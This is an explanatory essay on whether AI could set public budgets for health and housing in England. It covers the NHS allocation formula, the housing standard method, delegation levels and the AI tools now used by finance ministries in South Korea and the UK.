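# Could AI set public budgets for health services and house building, and where must human judgement remain?

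## How are health and housing budgets set, and what would it mean for AI to set them?

A public budget is a government's plan for how much it will spend over a period, and on what. Health services and housing are among the purposes that compete for the money. In most countries ministers and legislatures divide it, with help from economists, statisticians and published formulas, and some finance ministries now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of the work. Whether AI could divide the money itself depends a good deal on which decision is meant. "Setting the health budget" can mean a finance minister choosing a national total or a local body working out what it can afford this year, and software that suits one task may be useless for the other.

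England is a convenient example because the government publishes its spending plans and many of the rules behind them. UK ministers control health and housing in England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own services and receive a block grant.

### Five levels of decision

The Chancellor of the Exchequer, who heads the Treasury (the UK's finance ministry), chooses the total budget within fiscal rules that the government has written for itself, and Parliament approves the money. One of these rules, the stability rule, requires tax revenue to cover day-to-day spending. In HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government expects to meet that rule by £15 billion in 2029-30, a small margin compared with departmental budgets of more than £700 billion. The Office for Budget Responsibility, an independent official body, produces the forecasts behind such margins. Its economists use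 computer models, but three named people take full responsibility for the judgements in the forecast, as they state in the foreword to its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026).

The Treasury and ministries then divide the total between departments in a spending review, which fixes departments' budgets for several years. In HM Treasury's *Spending review 2025 speech* (2025), Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, told the Commons she was "allocating the envelope I set out in the Spring". She had set out the total in March, and ministers divided it between departments by June. Each department had to review its existing spending line by line, the first such review in 18 years, and find savings of at least 5%.

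At least in public, surprisingly little of the spending review involves weighing hospitals against homes. In *Spending review 2025*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Paxton (2025) welcomed the line-by-line work but found little evidence of departments working together, no substantial joint budgets, and no suggestion that spending in one department might produce savings in another. Paxton also wanted ministers to review welfare spending and tax reliefs directly alongside departmental budgets. Their omission is large for housing because housing benefit, which helps tenants pay their rent, is part of the welfare bill, not the housing ministry's budget.

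The government then distributes the money to local areas. NHS England, the national body that ministers have said they will abolish, uses a formula to set spending limits for integrated care boards, the local bodies that plan and pay for health care. Housing money takes several routes. Homes England, the government's housing agency, handles most grants for affordable homes outside London, and some elected mayors receive a single budget to spend on local priorities. Another formula estimates how many homes each council's area needs, but it doesn't allocate money.

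Within each area, officials choose between projects, such as individual hospitals or housing estates. The health department is paying for 25 new hospitals, and its list includes seven buildings made entirely of a crumbling lightweight concrete. Officials compare projects using the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging costs and benefits. In 2025 Reeves changed how officials use it. Delahunty, Wilmore and Riding, in *5 things we learned about the Spending Review*, describe one result, the "place-based business case", which lets officials judge a housing scheme together with the transport it needs.

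The final decisions determine what one person receives. A doctor decides whether to refer a patient for surgery. Council staff use the council's published scheme to decide who gets the next vacant council home. No minister takes part in either decision, but every decision higher up limits what the doctor and the council can offer.

In the United States, Congress approves most housing money each year. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer people, pay for whatever care the law entitles their members to, so nobody fixes most federal health spending in advance.

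### The current figures

British budgets separate day-to-day spending (wages, medicines, running costs) from capital spending, which buys or builds things that last. Ministers have set day-to-day budgets until 2028-29 and capital budgets until 2029-30. Financial years run from April to March. The plans below come from HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025). "Real" growth means growth after inflation.

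| £ billion | 2025-26 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 | Average real growth a year from 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, day-to-day | 202.0 | 232.0 | not yet set | 2.8% |
| Health, capital | 13.6 | 14.8 | 14.6 | 0.0% |
| Housing ministry, day-to-day | 4.1 | 4.2 | not yet set | −1.4% |
| Housing ministry, capital | 8.8 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 0.0% |

The housing rows cover everything that the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government does apart from its main grant to councils, so they include high streets and regeneration as well as homes. Growth rates also depend on the starting year. In real terms, health capital spending does not grow from 2025-26, but it grows by 3.2% a year if measured from 2023-24. Using the earlier year, ministers could announce a rise of more than 20%.

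The Resolution Foundation's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) calculates that health received 90% of all the planned increases in departments' day-to-day budgets. Housing received a ten-year, £39 billion programme of grants for social and affordable homes, running from 2026-27 to 2035-36. That averages £3.9 billion a year, compared with £2.3 billion a year at the time of the announcement, according to the BBC's *Key points at a glance from the Spending Review*. Ministers called it the biggest boost in a generation. After adjusting for inflation, Birch, in *Is the Spending Review really as ‘transformative’*, a column for the trade magazine Inside Housing, put yearly investment about 40% above the previous programme but still 20% below its level at the end of the last Labour government.

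Each year the Health Secretary turns the plan into legal limits for the NHS. The Department of Health and Social Care's *2026 to 2027 financial directions to NHS England* (2026) set the revenue limit, which covers running costs, at £215.4 billion for the national body, the local boards and the hospital trusts together. About £205.2 billion of that is money within the department's Treasury limit, and most of the rest is accounting items such as the falling value of buildings. The separate capital limit of £5.0 billion is much smaller than the capital figure in the table because it leaves out national programmes.

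The government has already changed these plans. In the summer of 2026 it took at least 1% of every department's capital budget over four years to fund defence, and more from transport and energy, according to Civil Service World's *Defence Investment Plan largely funded by reallocating departments' capital budgets* (2026). That left a gap of £4.7 billion. Coe (2026) reports in *The Budget* that on 28 October John Healey, the new Chancellor, cut departments' capital budgets by a further 1% from 2027-28 to 2029-30 to raise £3 billion. The other £1.7 billion came from the Treasury's own capital reserve.

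Health loses £1 billion of capital over four years, according to HSJ's *Treasury takes £1bn from health capital for defence* (2026). Applying the two 1% cuts to the department's 2025 plans gives almost exactly that figure. The same calculation for the housing ministry gives about £660 million, if the Treasury applied the cuts there at the same rate. But Healey also added £1.5 billion to the affordable homes programme in the same Budget, so housing probably came out ahead.

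A flat percentage cut is about the simplest way to allocate a budget. Nobody has to judge whether a hospital roof matters more than a railway bridge, and each department decides for itself what to give up. Anyone assessing an AI's proposals should compare them with decisions like this, as well as with the careful weighing of options that textbooks describe.

Ministers will reopen the budgets for 2028-29 and 2029-30 at the next spending review, due in 2027. Healey has warned colleagues to expect more "hard decisions" (LBC, *Healey warns of more ‘hard decisions’ and departmental spending cuts*).

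### Why health and housing money behave differently

In 2028-29 about 94% of the health department's budget will go on day-to-day costs. Most of this money buys care in the year the NHS spends it, and the costs recur the following year because nurses still need to be paid. A health minister who receives a one-off sum can use it to repair a ward but cannot safely hire permanent staff.

About two-thirds of the housing ministry's budget is capital. A home costs a lot to build but shelters people for decades, so its estimated value depends heavily on how far ahead one looks. The campaign group Shelter and the consultancy Pragmatix Advisory have modelled cancelling certain council housing debts and building 280,000 council homes. In Shelter's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), the scheme pays for itself within 20 years and yields a net benefit of £141.5 billion over 60 years. Shelter wants the homes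 built, so its figure deserves some caution. Still, a government that counted only the next five years' costs and benefits would reject nearly any housing scheme in favour of nearly any clinic, so by choosing that period it would already have chosen clinics over housing.

The government also has less control over what a housing budget achieves. Private firms build most new homes in England, and they build when they expect to sell at a profit. The government wants 1.5 million homes by the end of the Parliament, but Birch cites analysis by the property firm Savills that private building will come nowhere near the rate required. In October 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility lowered its forecast of housing output by 190,000, according to *Healey targets sovereign wealth funds but avoids domestic tax raids* (Peace, 2026). Councils and housing associations also build homes, but how many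 they can build depends on rents, debts and the cost of borrowing. Shelter complains that the Budget did not reduce councils' housing debts or make their borrowing cheaper. It expects current funding to deliver not much more than 18,000 homes for social rent a year, and thinks England needs 90,000.

Ministers therefore use other tools as well as grants. In the 2025 review they let social landlords raise rents by one percentage point more than inflation each year for ten years, and offered them £2.5 billion in cheap loans. They had already loosened planning rules, which the official forecasters expected to help raise housebuilding to its highest level in 40 years by 2029-30. An AI system that set only the grant budget would control just one of these tools, and it could easily count homes built because of cheaper loans or a rising market as results of its grants.

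### What handing the work to AI could mean

Most of the AI in question is machine learning. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rule for turning inputs into outputs from past data, instead of having a programmer write it. Given ten years of hospital records, along with the weather and the age of the local population, it can find the pattern that best links these to emergency admissions and use it to predict next winter's admissions. A language model is a machine-learning model trained on text. It can read a department's 300-page bid, answer questions about it and draft a reply.

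Every such system needs an objective, a quantity that its makers set it to maximise or minimise. For the admissions model, the objective might be to minimise average error. For a model that proposes budgets, it might be to maximise years of healthy life, homes completed, or patients treated within 18 weeks. Anything its makers leave out of the objective has no effect on what the model proposes. A system designed only to complete as many homes as possible for £39 billion would favour small flats on cheap land, whether or not anybody wanted to live there.

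Designers often cannot measure what matters, so they use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. For example, they can use past spending on a patient to estimate how ill the patient is. This works only when spending rises and falls with illness, so it fails for a sick person who never managed to see a doctor and therefore cost the NHS nothing.

"AI sets the budget" can describe very different arrangements, and four degrees of delegation cover most of them.

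- **AI supplies information.** A model forecasts emergency admissions for each area, and Treasury officials use the forecast, or ignore it, when they settle the health budget.
- **AI recommends.** A model ranks housing associations' bids for grants and proposes an amount for each. Officials at Homes England approve, change or reject every proposal.
- **AI decides unless a person intervenes.** A system recalculates each care board's share of the money every quarter, and the new amounts take effect after ten days unless an official stops them.
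- **AI decides.** The system moves money between hospitals and homes as its estimates change, and no official reviews the payments. People could still switch it off or rewrite its objective, but they would have no part in any single allocation.

The degree of delegation matters separately from the level of the budget decision. Letting AI award small repair grants on its own, within a total that ministers have fixed, might worry few people. But even a recommendation on the split between departments could move billions of pounds if ministers tended to accept it.

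People debating budgets often confuse three tasks that AI could be given. The first is predicting what will happen. The lower forecast for housing output is a prediction, and a model can learn from past data to make such predictions well because they can soon be checked against what happened.

The second is estimating what extra money would achieve. Shelter's analysts expect the additional £1.5 billion to give around 7,000 more households a social home. Nobody can check that by observation, because nobody can observe how many of those households would have got a home if Healey had not spent the money. A model that predicts well will not necessarily estimate the effect of spending well. It may correctly predict which hospitals will be fullest next January, yet an extra £1 million may do more good elsewhere if the fullest hospitals are short of nurses and cannot recruit them in time.

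The third act is deciding what matters. Even if a minister knew exactly how many households £1.5 billion would house and how many operations it would buy, they would still have to decide how many operations are worth one family's move out of temporary accommodation. A model can work out what follows from that judgement, but only if its objective already includes it.

A single line of a budget can combine a prediction, an estimate of what money will achieve and a political decision. HM Treasury attached a promise to the health settlement that, by the end of the Parliament, 92% of patients will start non-urgent treatment within 18 weeks of referral. The promise relies on a prediction of how many people will need treatment and an estimate of what the money will achieve if the NHS also raises its productivity by 2% a year. It was a political decision to use waits for non-urgent treatment as the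 yardstick, ahead of, for example, deaths or mental illness.

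## Where do formulas already divide the money?

English officials already rely heavily on formulas when national departments pass money to local areas. NHS England uses one to help divide £129.2 billion between 36 integrated care boards in 2026/27. The housing ministry uses another to work out how many homes each council should plan for. Neither formula is AI in the usual sense, but the NHS one comes close because statisticians fitted many of its numbers to the records of millions of patients, much as engineers fit a machine-learning model. Both formulas also contain numbers that people chose by judgement, and the fiercest arguments have been about those.

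### How the NHS formula works

An allocation formula is a published rule that turns data about places or people into shares of a fixed sum of money. The NHS has had one in broadly its present form since 1976. The Advisory Committee on Resource Allocation (ACRA), an independent committee of academics, GPs, NHS managers and public health experts, has recommended changes to it since 1997, according to NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence* (2024). The guiding principle is that people with equal need should have equal opportunity of access to care. In NHS England's *Allocations (ICB core services) Baseline construction 2026/27*, £129.2 billion goes to core services such as hospitals, mental health care and prescribed medicines. GP services and specialised treatments have their own formulas.

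The method, weighted capitation, shares money by population but counts each person as more or less than one, according to estimated need and local costs. A board with 3% of England's weighted population has a target of 3% of the money. The formula therefore measures need only relative to other places. If the Treasury halved the NHS budget, every board's target share would stay the same, and the calculation would not show that patients were going without care.

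NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025) starts its population count with the patients on GP lists, averaged over a year and projected forward. This leaves out anyone not registered with a GP. The Advisory Committee on Resource Allocation (ACRA) has considered correcting for this but found no reliable data on how many unregistered people live in each area or what care they need.

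Analysts then estimate need separately for each type of care. General hospital care makes up 60% of the need estimate, mental health 14%, community services 11.4%, prescribing 8.7% and maternity 4.1%. Out-of-hours GP care and similar services account for the remaining 1.8%. These percentages are based on expected spending in 2028/29.

For the hospital part, analysts took everyone registered with a GP in April 2018 and added up what each person's hospital care cost over the following year. They then tested whether information already on record would have predicted that cost, using each person's age, sex, ethnicity, household type and diagnoses from any hospital stay in the previous two years, and many facts about their neighbourhood and GP practice. A regression, the standard statistical technique for this, gave each characteristic a weight, and the analysts discarded the neighbourhood and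 practice variables with the weakest links to cost. Earlier diagnoses and age mattered most in predicting cost.

The model in NHS England's *Update of the formula for general and acute hospital services* (2022) explains 89.4% of the variation in costs between GP practices, compared with 85.0% for its predecessor. This doesn't mean it can predict one patient's costs nearly as well, because individual differences largely cancel out across the thousands of patients in a practice. That is fine for a formula that funds whole areas. A more serious limit is that the 89.4% measures how closely the model reproduces past spending. If the NHS had spent too little on some group of patients, a formula based on a perfectly fitting model would underfund them again. For 2026/27, NHS England used newer population figures but hospital weights fitted to 2018/19 costs, which predate the pandemic.

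### Where the analysts overrule the data

People who live near a large hospital tend to use it more than equally ill people an hour away. Analysts therefore include travel times, waiting times and similar "supply variables" in the regression to separate the effect of nearby services from the effect of illness. When they calculate each area's share of the money, they replace its own values for these variables with the national averages. Suppose the regression showed that an extra half-hour of travel reduced a person's yearly cost by £50. If analysts used each area's actual travel times, a remote area would receive less money because its residents already struggled to reach a hospital.

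Somebody has to decide which variables reflect supply and which reflect need, because the regression can't determine this. Ethnicity is the clearest case. Some ethnic groups had lower hospital costs than White British patients, even after the model adjusted for the other variables. Taken literally, this meant they needed less care. ACRA assumed they were not getting care they needed, and recommended setting the negative weights to zero. NHS England's analysts thought many of these groups probably had greater needs than White British patients, but had no evidence of how much greater, so the weights were set to zero. This seems a sensible correction, but it was a human decision that went against the fitted model's results.

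Changes in record-keeping can also shift money between areas. When the analysts brought in newer data for 2022/23, estimated hospital need shifted towards areas with younger populations. Eighteen of the 106 local areas lost more than 5% of their weighted population for hospital care, and the new data accounted for 85% of that fall. Hospitals had started to record more diagnoses for each stay, particularly in London, where the average rose from 3.8 in 2013 to 5.4 in 2018, compared with a rise from 4.0 to 5.1 in the North East and Yorkshire. A new price list for hospital treatment also contributed. NHS England did not believe that younger people had become sicker. The new estimates were probably more accurate, but a health manager in the North East could reasonably object that the area had lost part of its share because of how hospitals elsewhere kept their records.

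Some parts of the formula are based on much more limited data. For community services, analysts used district nursing records from eight local NHS bodies in Kent and the West Midlands, because no suitable national dataset existed. They now use this model to distribute half of the community services money, and the hospital model to distribute the other half.

The last set of adjustments covers costs that local managers cannot avoid. Staff, land and buildings cost more in London, and ambulances travel further in the countryside. Some hospitals still pay high interest on privately financed buildings. The formula also adds about £111 million to boards' targets for eight remote hospitals, including £20.3 million for St Mary's on the Isle of Wight. To qualify, a hospital must have fewer than 200,000 people within an hour's travel, and at least 10% of the people it serves must be an hour or more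 from the next emergency department, so a hospital at 9% would get nothing.

### Who chose the inequalities weight?

A formula fitted to past use of services misses unmet need, the needs of people whom nobody treated. NHS England tries to make up for this by distributing part of the money according to avoidable mortality, meaning deaths that prevention or timely treatment could have averted, mostly among people under 75. This part has a weight of 10.2% in core services, 15% in GP services and 5% in specialised services. Leaving aside local costs, the calculation for any area is:

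target share = (1 − w) × share of modelled need + w × share of the inequalities part

The inequalities weight is *w*. In this example, two areas, A and B, share £10 billion and have equal populations and equal modelled need. More people die avoidably in B, so B gets 60% of the inequalities part and A gets 40%.

| Inequalities weight | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £5,000m | £5,000m |
| 10.2% | £4,898m | £5,102m |
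| 15% | £4,850m | £5,150m |

Raising the weight from 10.2% to 15% moves £48 million from A to B, even though levels of illness in both areas are unchanged. B's board can spend the extra money on any of its core services, including ones that its poorest residents rarely use.

NHS England's *Review of the health inequalities adjustment to the CCG funding formulae* (2022) describes the size of the health inequalities weight as "a policy decision rather than a technical judgment". A 10% weight then covered about £9.1 billion and moved about £1 billion between areas. If the proportions are still similar, the current weight moves about £1.4 billion, and raising it to 15% would move roughly £0.7 billion more.

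This weight was 15% before 2011 and 10% in 2011 and 2012, according to *Give and take*, an article from HFMA, the professional body for NHS finance staff. ACRA then reviewed the formula. It could not establish whether the 10% weight or the method behind it was right, and it recommended a formula without the adjustment. NHS England rejected that formula because it lacked the adjustment, as Earl Howe, then a health minister, told the House of Lords in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 27th November 2013* (2013). The following month, NHS England (2013) announced a weight of 10% for the local bodies that paid for most care, the same as under the old system. It chose 15% for GP services, which it thought had a central role in tackling deprivation.

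Two years later, in *Allocation of resources to NHS England and the commissioning sector*, NHS England's finance chief told the board that some research showed benefits from investing in deprived areas (Baumann, 2015). But the evidence was inconclusive about how much good each additional sum would do, "and thus how much to invest". Baumann proposed keeping both weights unchanged. For specialised services, which had no such adjustment, Baumann proposed one of 5%, expecting less unmet need there.

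NHS England handed out an extra £200 million for health inequalities in 2022/23. It then merged the money into the main budget and raised the weight slightly, to 10.2%, to preserve the money's effect, rather than calculating the figure from data on illness. ACRA still says it cannot make an evidence-based recommendation on the size of any of the three weights.

Baumann lacked an estimate of the marginal benefit, the good done by the next pound spent, in places where many people die avoidably. AI might help researchers to produce one. ACRA seems interested in the technology, since the *ACRA member candidate information pack* lists practical experience of AI and machine learning among the expertise the committee would like. But a model that raised the fit from 89.4% to 95% would not change the inequalities weight, because fit measures how closely a model matches past spending. Even with a reliable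 estimate of marginal benefit, someone would have to decide how much total health to give up, if necessary, to distribute health more equally.

Who sets the formula's weights may soon change. *Integrated Care Boards* (Smyth, 2025), a health minister's written answer, describes the allocation process as independent of the government. Ministers have nonetheless told the UK Parliament that they will ask the Advisory Committee on Resource Allocation (ACRA) how allocations could do more to reduce health inequalities. NHS England had commissioned that review by January 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*. Ministers could again set the weights if Parliament passes the law to abolish NHS England. Many of NHS England's functions are already moving into the health department, according to its *Review of progress in 2025/26*.

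### The speed limit

NHS England moves boards slowly towards their targets under its convergence rules, which ACRA has no part in setting. Each board first gets an increase for inflation and demand, which averages 2.73% for core services in 2026/27. A board more than 3% below its target gets an extra half a percentage point, and a board more than 3% above gets half a point less. For a board within 2.5% of its target, the adjustment is about a tenth of the gap, so a board 2% below gets an extra 0.2 points.

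The two boards furthest from their targets show how this works in practice.

| | Surrey and Sussex | Birmingham and Solihull |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget (2025/26) | £6,286m | £3,219m |
| Target | £6,021m | £3,350m |
| Distance from target | +4.4% | −3.9% |
| Growth in 2026/27 | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Distance after 2026/27 | +3.9% | −3.3% |
| Distance after 2027/28 | +3.3% | −2.8% |

Surrey and Sussex began £265 million above its target and still received an increase. Birmingham and Solihull began £130 million below its target, but its funding grew only slightly faster, partly because the increase for demand is lower where the weighted population is growing slowly. Progress slows further as a board gets closer to its target. A board that closes a tenth of its remaining gap each year takes between six and seven years to halve it.

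NHS England moves areas towards their formula shares gradually because a board that lost 4% of its budget overnight would have to close services, and one that gained 4% might struggle to find the staff to spend it on. In 2013 NHS England's own board considered seven speeds of change and chose one under which no area took a real-terms cut. A commentary in HSJ described the decision as the first of its kind taken in public and independently of government. Moving gradually means that past allocations still partly determine what each area receives.

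That influence is limited because most boards are already close to the share that the formula gives them. Before the 2026-27 round, 15 of the 36 boards were above target, by a combined £880 million, or 0.7% of the total. For the few boards that are far from their target, the speed limit can matter more than the inequalities weight, which people argue about most. Ministers also pay out some money outside the formula, including £2.2 billion in 2025-26 to support NHS organisations in deficit. They intend to phase out this support from 2026-27.

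### The housing formula

The housing ministry's formula, the "standard method", gives each council a yearly number of homes to plan for, but it doesn't set grants. The council uses this number to draw up its local plan, which identifies land for building. If the council can't show enough land for the next five years, developers find it easier to win permission for sites the council didn't want to use.

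The current version, from December 2024, needs only two facts about an area, the number of existing homes and the affordability ratio. The ratio is the median house price divided by the median yearly earnings of people who work there, averaged over five years. The calculation is:

baseline = 0.8% of existing homes

multiplier = 1 + 0.95 × (ratio − 5) ÷ 5

The multiplier applies only where the affordability ratio is above 5. In the ministry's worked example, an area has 62,500 homes, which gives a baseline of 500 new homes a year. Its ratio is 9, so the multiplier is 1 + 0.95 × 0.8, or 1.76. The area should plan for 500 × 1.76 = 880 homes a year.

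High prices raise the number because ministers see them as a sign that there are too few homes. That is reasonable up to a point, but nobody derived the 0.95 in the multiplier by working out how many extra homes would bring the ratio down from 9 to 5.

### The "mutant algorithm" and its successors

The first standard method, introduced in 2018, started from official projections of household growth and added a smaller amount for high house prices. Within months the Office for National Statistics published lower projections. The ministry calculated that these would reduce the national total from about 269,000 homes a year to about 213,000, while the government wanted 300,000. The ministry told councils to keep using the older projections.

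Besides its convenient argument, the ministry had a respectable one. Statisticians project households from past trends, and adults who can't afford to leave their parents' home don't form a household. A shortage of homes therefore reduces the projected need for them. Unmet need in the NHS is a similar problem, and in both cases officials overruled the data for a reason that they could not confirm from it.

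In August 2020 the government proposed a new version of the housing formula. It would start from household projections or 0.5% of existing homes, whichever was higher, add more where affordability had worsened over ten years, and remove a cap that had limited increases. The total came to about 337,000 homes a year. Numbers rose steeply in many rural and suburban areas of southern England, often with Conservative MPs, and fell in some northern cities. Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, had just blamed a "mutant algorithm" for that summer's unfair exam grades, and opponents of the housing plan, many of them Conservatives, used the same phrase about it.

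The name was a little unfair, because the formula was a few lines of arithmetic that any councillor could check with a calculator. The rebellion started when councillors did so. In December 2020 ministers dropped the proposal. They returned to the 2018 method and added 35% to the numbers for the 20 largest cities and urban centres, which brought the total to just under 300,000. In 2023 ministers made the numbers explicitly advisory, and the Labour government elected in 2024 made them compulsory again, with a new formula.

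| Version | Starting point | Multiplier at a ratio of 9 | National total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Projected new households | 1.31 | about 269,000 |
| August 2020 proposal | Projected households or 0.5% of homes | 1.31, plus 0.25 for each point the ratio had risen in ten years | about 337,000 |
| December 2020 | As 2018, plus 35% in 20 urban areas | 1.31 | just under 300,000 |
| July 2024 proposal | 0.8% of homes | 1.75 | about 372,000 |
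| December 2024 | 0.8% of homes | 1.76 | about 370,000 |

It is doubtful that all these totals measure the country's need for housing. In July 2024 the ministry proposed a multiplier that started to rise at a ratio of 4. After consultation it raised the starting point to 5 and made the slope steeper. For an area with 62,500 homes, this cut the number from 650 to 595 if the ratio was 6, and raised it from 1,100 to 1,165 if the ratio was 12. London's total rose by about 7,000, but the national total changed by only about 0.3%.

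The government's promise of 1.5 million homes works out at 300,000 a year, so a total of 370,000 allows for 70,000 planned homes a year to go unbuilt. It is legitimate to choose a national target and then share it out, and the NHS formula also divides a total that ministers have already fixed. But NHS England states openly that its formula measures only relative need, while the housing ministry calls its result "local housing need", as though the 880 had been measured in the area. It would be more accurate to call it the area's share of 370,000.

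This kind of tuning would be harder to spot in a more complicated model. An official could adjust a machine-learning model's objective until its local figures added up to the minister's target, and outsiders would see only a set of plausible local estimates.

### Are formulas better than bargaining?

Without a formula, a minister or senior official usually decides case by case, and each area argues for its own share. Under a formula, two areas with the same recorded facts get the same target, whoever represents them in Parliament. It is also harder for one area to obtain a favour, because any change to the rule alters every other area's share.

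Formulas can also be very open to scrutiny. NHS England's *Allocations*, the web page for the current round, has 17 supporting spreadsheets, some with figures for every GP practice, and a tool that lets local officials compare neighbourhoods. A critic can find the 10.2%, change it and see who would gain, which nobody could do with a deal struck in a minister's office.

Lobbying still happens, but it moves to the choice of weights, as it did in 2013 and 2020. This is arguably an improvement, since people have to argue for a rule that would apply everywhere, but only if they understand the rule. The small group of local NHS bodies that ACRA's reviewers spoke to for the 2022 review were not generally familiar with the inequalities adjustment, even though it affected their own budgets and everything had been published.

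A formula also repeats its mistakes. A bad assumption about diagnoses or household projections affects every area that shares the feature, possibly for years, whereas an official who misjudges one hospital harms one town. Formulas also respond slowly to change. When a large employer closes, the effects take time to show up in deaths and diagnoses, and the local board waits longer still for convergence to bring it the money.

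The NHS formula is probably a better way to share money between 36 boards than bargaining, largely because people can inspect it and overrule it. More powerful models could make both harder. ACRA's criteria require that specialists can explain a formula to non-specialists in plain English, and they favour fewer variables. A regression with many weights is already hard to reconcile with those criteria. A neural network might predict hospital costs somewhat better, but ACRA would have to decide how much extra accuracy would justify leaving a board unable to find out why its share had fallen.

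## What are finance ministries using AI for now?

Finance ministries mostly use AI for office work and forecasting. A few have started using it to look for savings or to advise officials on where money should go. Most of the evidence comes from ministers' announcements and press reports, because finance ministries have published much less about their AI tools than NHS England has about its funding formula, for which it publishes the weights.

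### Mainly paperwork and forecasts

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes three kinds of use in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025). Task automation handles chores such as data entry. Predictive AI forecasts spending or warns of financial trouble. Prescriptive AI also suggests what to do, such as how to divide a budget. On the scale of delegation, predictive AI supplies information and prescriptive AI makes recommendations.

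Most ministries were working on automation and prediction. Academics had argued that AI could balance spending goals that people see as conflicting, but the OECD had not found any real cases of this.

Brazil's treasury uses AI to sort local governments' spending into standard categories. This used to take 1,000 hours of staff time and now takes eight, with 97% accuracy. In France, the tax agency trained a model to spot towns heading for financial difficulty. It tried the model on 2,500 towns in 2022 and flagged about 40% of them. An older algorithm had not flagged about 17% of those, or roughly 170 towns. The OECD doesn't say how many of the 170 actually ran into trouble, so it is hard to tell whether the new model is more accurate or just flags more towns.

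A later survey of government as a whole, reported in the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), found that 31 of 36 member countries used AI for internal processes and 27 used it in public services. Only 13 used it to support policymaking, compared with 11 of 33 in the previous survey. The OECD did not report spending decisions separately, but they are only one part of policymaking, so presumably fewer countries used AI for them. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, before most of the tools described here existed, and the United States and Germany did not take part.

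### South Korea's search for overlapping programmes

South Korea has announced some of the most detailed plans. Its Ministry of Planning and Budget wants an "AI budget assistant" in full use by May 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Budget ministry turns to AI to help steer fiscal planning*. Staff will type in questions, and a language model will answer them using past budget requests, programme descriptions, statistics and internal reviews. An official considering a new home-repair grant could ask which ministries already pay for repairs and how their budgets have changed over ten years.

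The ministry first has to collect these files, which are scattered across officials' own computers, messaging systems and file servers, and then convert them into formats that a model can use. This may be harder than getting the model to answer questions, since finance ministries have told the OECD that poor data and limits on sharing it often hold up AI projects before they start. Korea has a head start because its financial management system, dBrain+, has been running since 2022 and connects 63 systems from 46 institutions. Officials already use AI on its data to look for financial risks, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, which also describes the system.

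*Ministry of Planning and Budget to deploy AI for budget drafting* (Yang, 2026) describes the assistant as one of five planned tools. Of the others, one would analyse economic statistics, one would monitor bills that would cost money, and one would help officials outline reports. The fifth, the "Expenditure Magnifier", would identify programmes for efficiency review, and it comes closest to a spending decision.

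The ministry planned to build the Magnifier in December 2026. Kim reports in *정부, 내년 예산 44.2조 지출효율화…AI로 중복·낭비 찾는다* that it will look for overlap and waste by comparing complaints from the National Assembly, auditors and the press with each programme's official description. Officials will also use it to search research reports and foreign examples for possible remedies. This is a recommending system, at least for choosing which programmes to examine. Officials will still decide what to cut, but a housing scheme that has had bad press will be more likely to come up for review than an equally wasteful one that no journalist has noticed.

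The Korea Times' *Budget ministry to start early review of 2028 spending cuts* (2026) mentions these AI plans alongside 88 savings measures worth 44.2 trillion won ($33.4 billion) in the 2027 budget proposal. People found these savings before the Magnifier existed. Kim describes a task force of officials from 41 ministries and agencies and about 80 outside members, which held 104 meetings and came up with more than 300 possible measures.

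Nearly three-quarters of the savings, 32.5 trillion won, came from a proposal to change the formula for local education grants, tying them to economic growth and the number of school-age children instead of tax revenue. Another 1.5 trillion won came from paying unemployment benefit for six days a week instead of seven and tightening the rules for a bonus paid to people who find work early. Officials could not have found either saving by searching for duplicate programmes, because both depend on a judgement about how much schools or unemployed people should receive.

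The task force also reviewed 472 support schemes for small businesses. It merged or closed 88 and cut 144, saving 4.0 trillion won, about 9% of the total. The Magnifier could probably speed up this kind of work. But if the 2027 budget is typical, even an excellent tool for finding overlaps would account for a fairly small share of the government's savings.

Korea's science ministry has already used AI in a real budget review. Each May and June, outside experts assess the research projects that ministries want to fund the following year. For the 2027 budget, 166 experts reviewed proposals from 32 ministries and agencies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *R&D Budget Overhaul Begins*. The science ministry gave them a system built on Solar Open, a language model from the Korean company Upstage. It chose this model partly because it is small enough to run on limited computing resources.

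The developers trained the system on five years of budget requests, planning reports and expert reviews, and connected it to 12.43 million records of research output, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government R&D Budget Review Led by AI with Upstage Participation* (2026). At a demonstration, officials asked the system for projects similar to one under review, and it listed several and rated their similarity. It also compared the size of a proposed medical research programme with its earlier phase.

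Finance ministries mostly use AI to supply information. One of the experts also said that they could now quickly draft reviews of new projects, and a draft review can come close to being a recommendation.

The science ministry wants other ministries to use specialised AI too, to plan research projects and prepare their budget requests. Models would then help to write the requests as well as assess them. Ministries could learn to describe a project so that it didn't resemble any existing one, which would make the similarity ratings less useful.

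### The UK Treasury's tools

In early 2025, British ministers preparing the spending review could try out different budgets on a Treasury tool. They raised or cut each department's money, and if the total broke the fiscal rules, the screen flashed red and showed how much income tax would have to rise (Grice, 2025, *Let's play cost-cutting*). The Treasury wanted ministers to face these trade-offs together in small groups, instead of each asking for more money in private.

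Grice calls this an AI tool, though a spreadsheet can also add up budgets and compare the total with a limit. The ministers chose the figures, so the tool only supplied information. It could show them that their total was over the limit, but not whether a hospital or a housing estate would do more good.

Even so, its design might have led a minister who saw only the red screen to conclude that cutting spending was the only realistic choice. The warning treated the fiscal rules as fixed and expressed any overspend as a rise in income tax, which ministers had ruled out. Grice points out that Reeves had other options, such as changing the rules to allow more borrowing for defence, or extending a freeze on tax thresholds to raise about £4 billion.

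The exercise didn't end the usual arguments either. Liz Kendall, then the work and pensions secretary, had found £5 billion of welfare savings and wanted to spend some of it on helping claimants into work, while the Treasury wanted to keep the money. They disagreed about whether to count savings that would come years later, and adding up the budgets could not settle the question.

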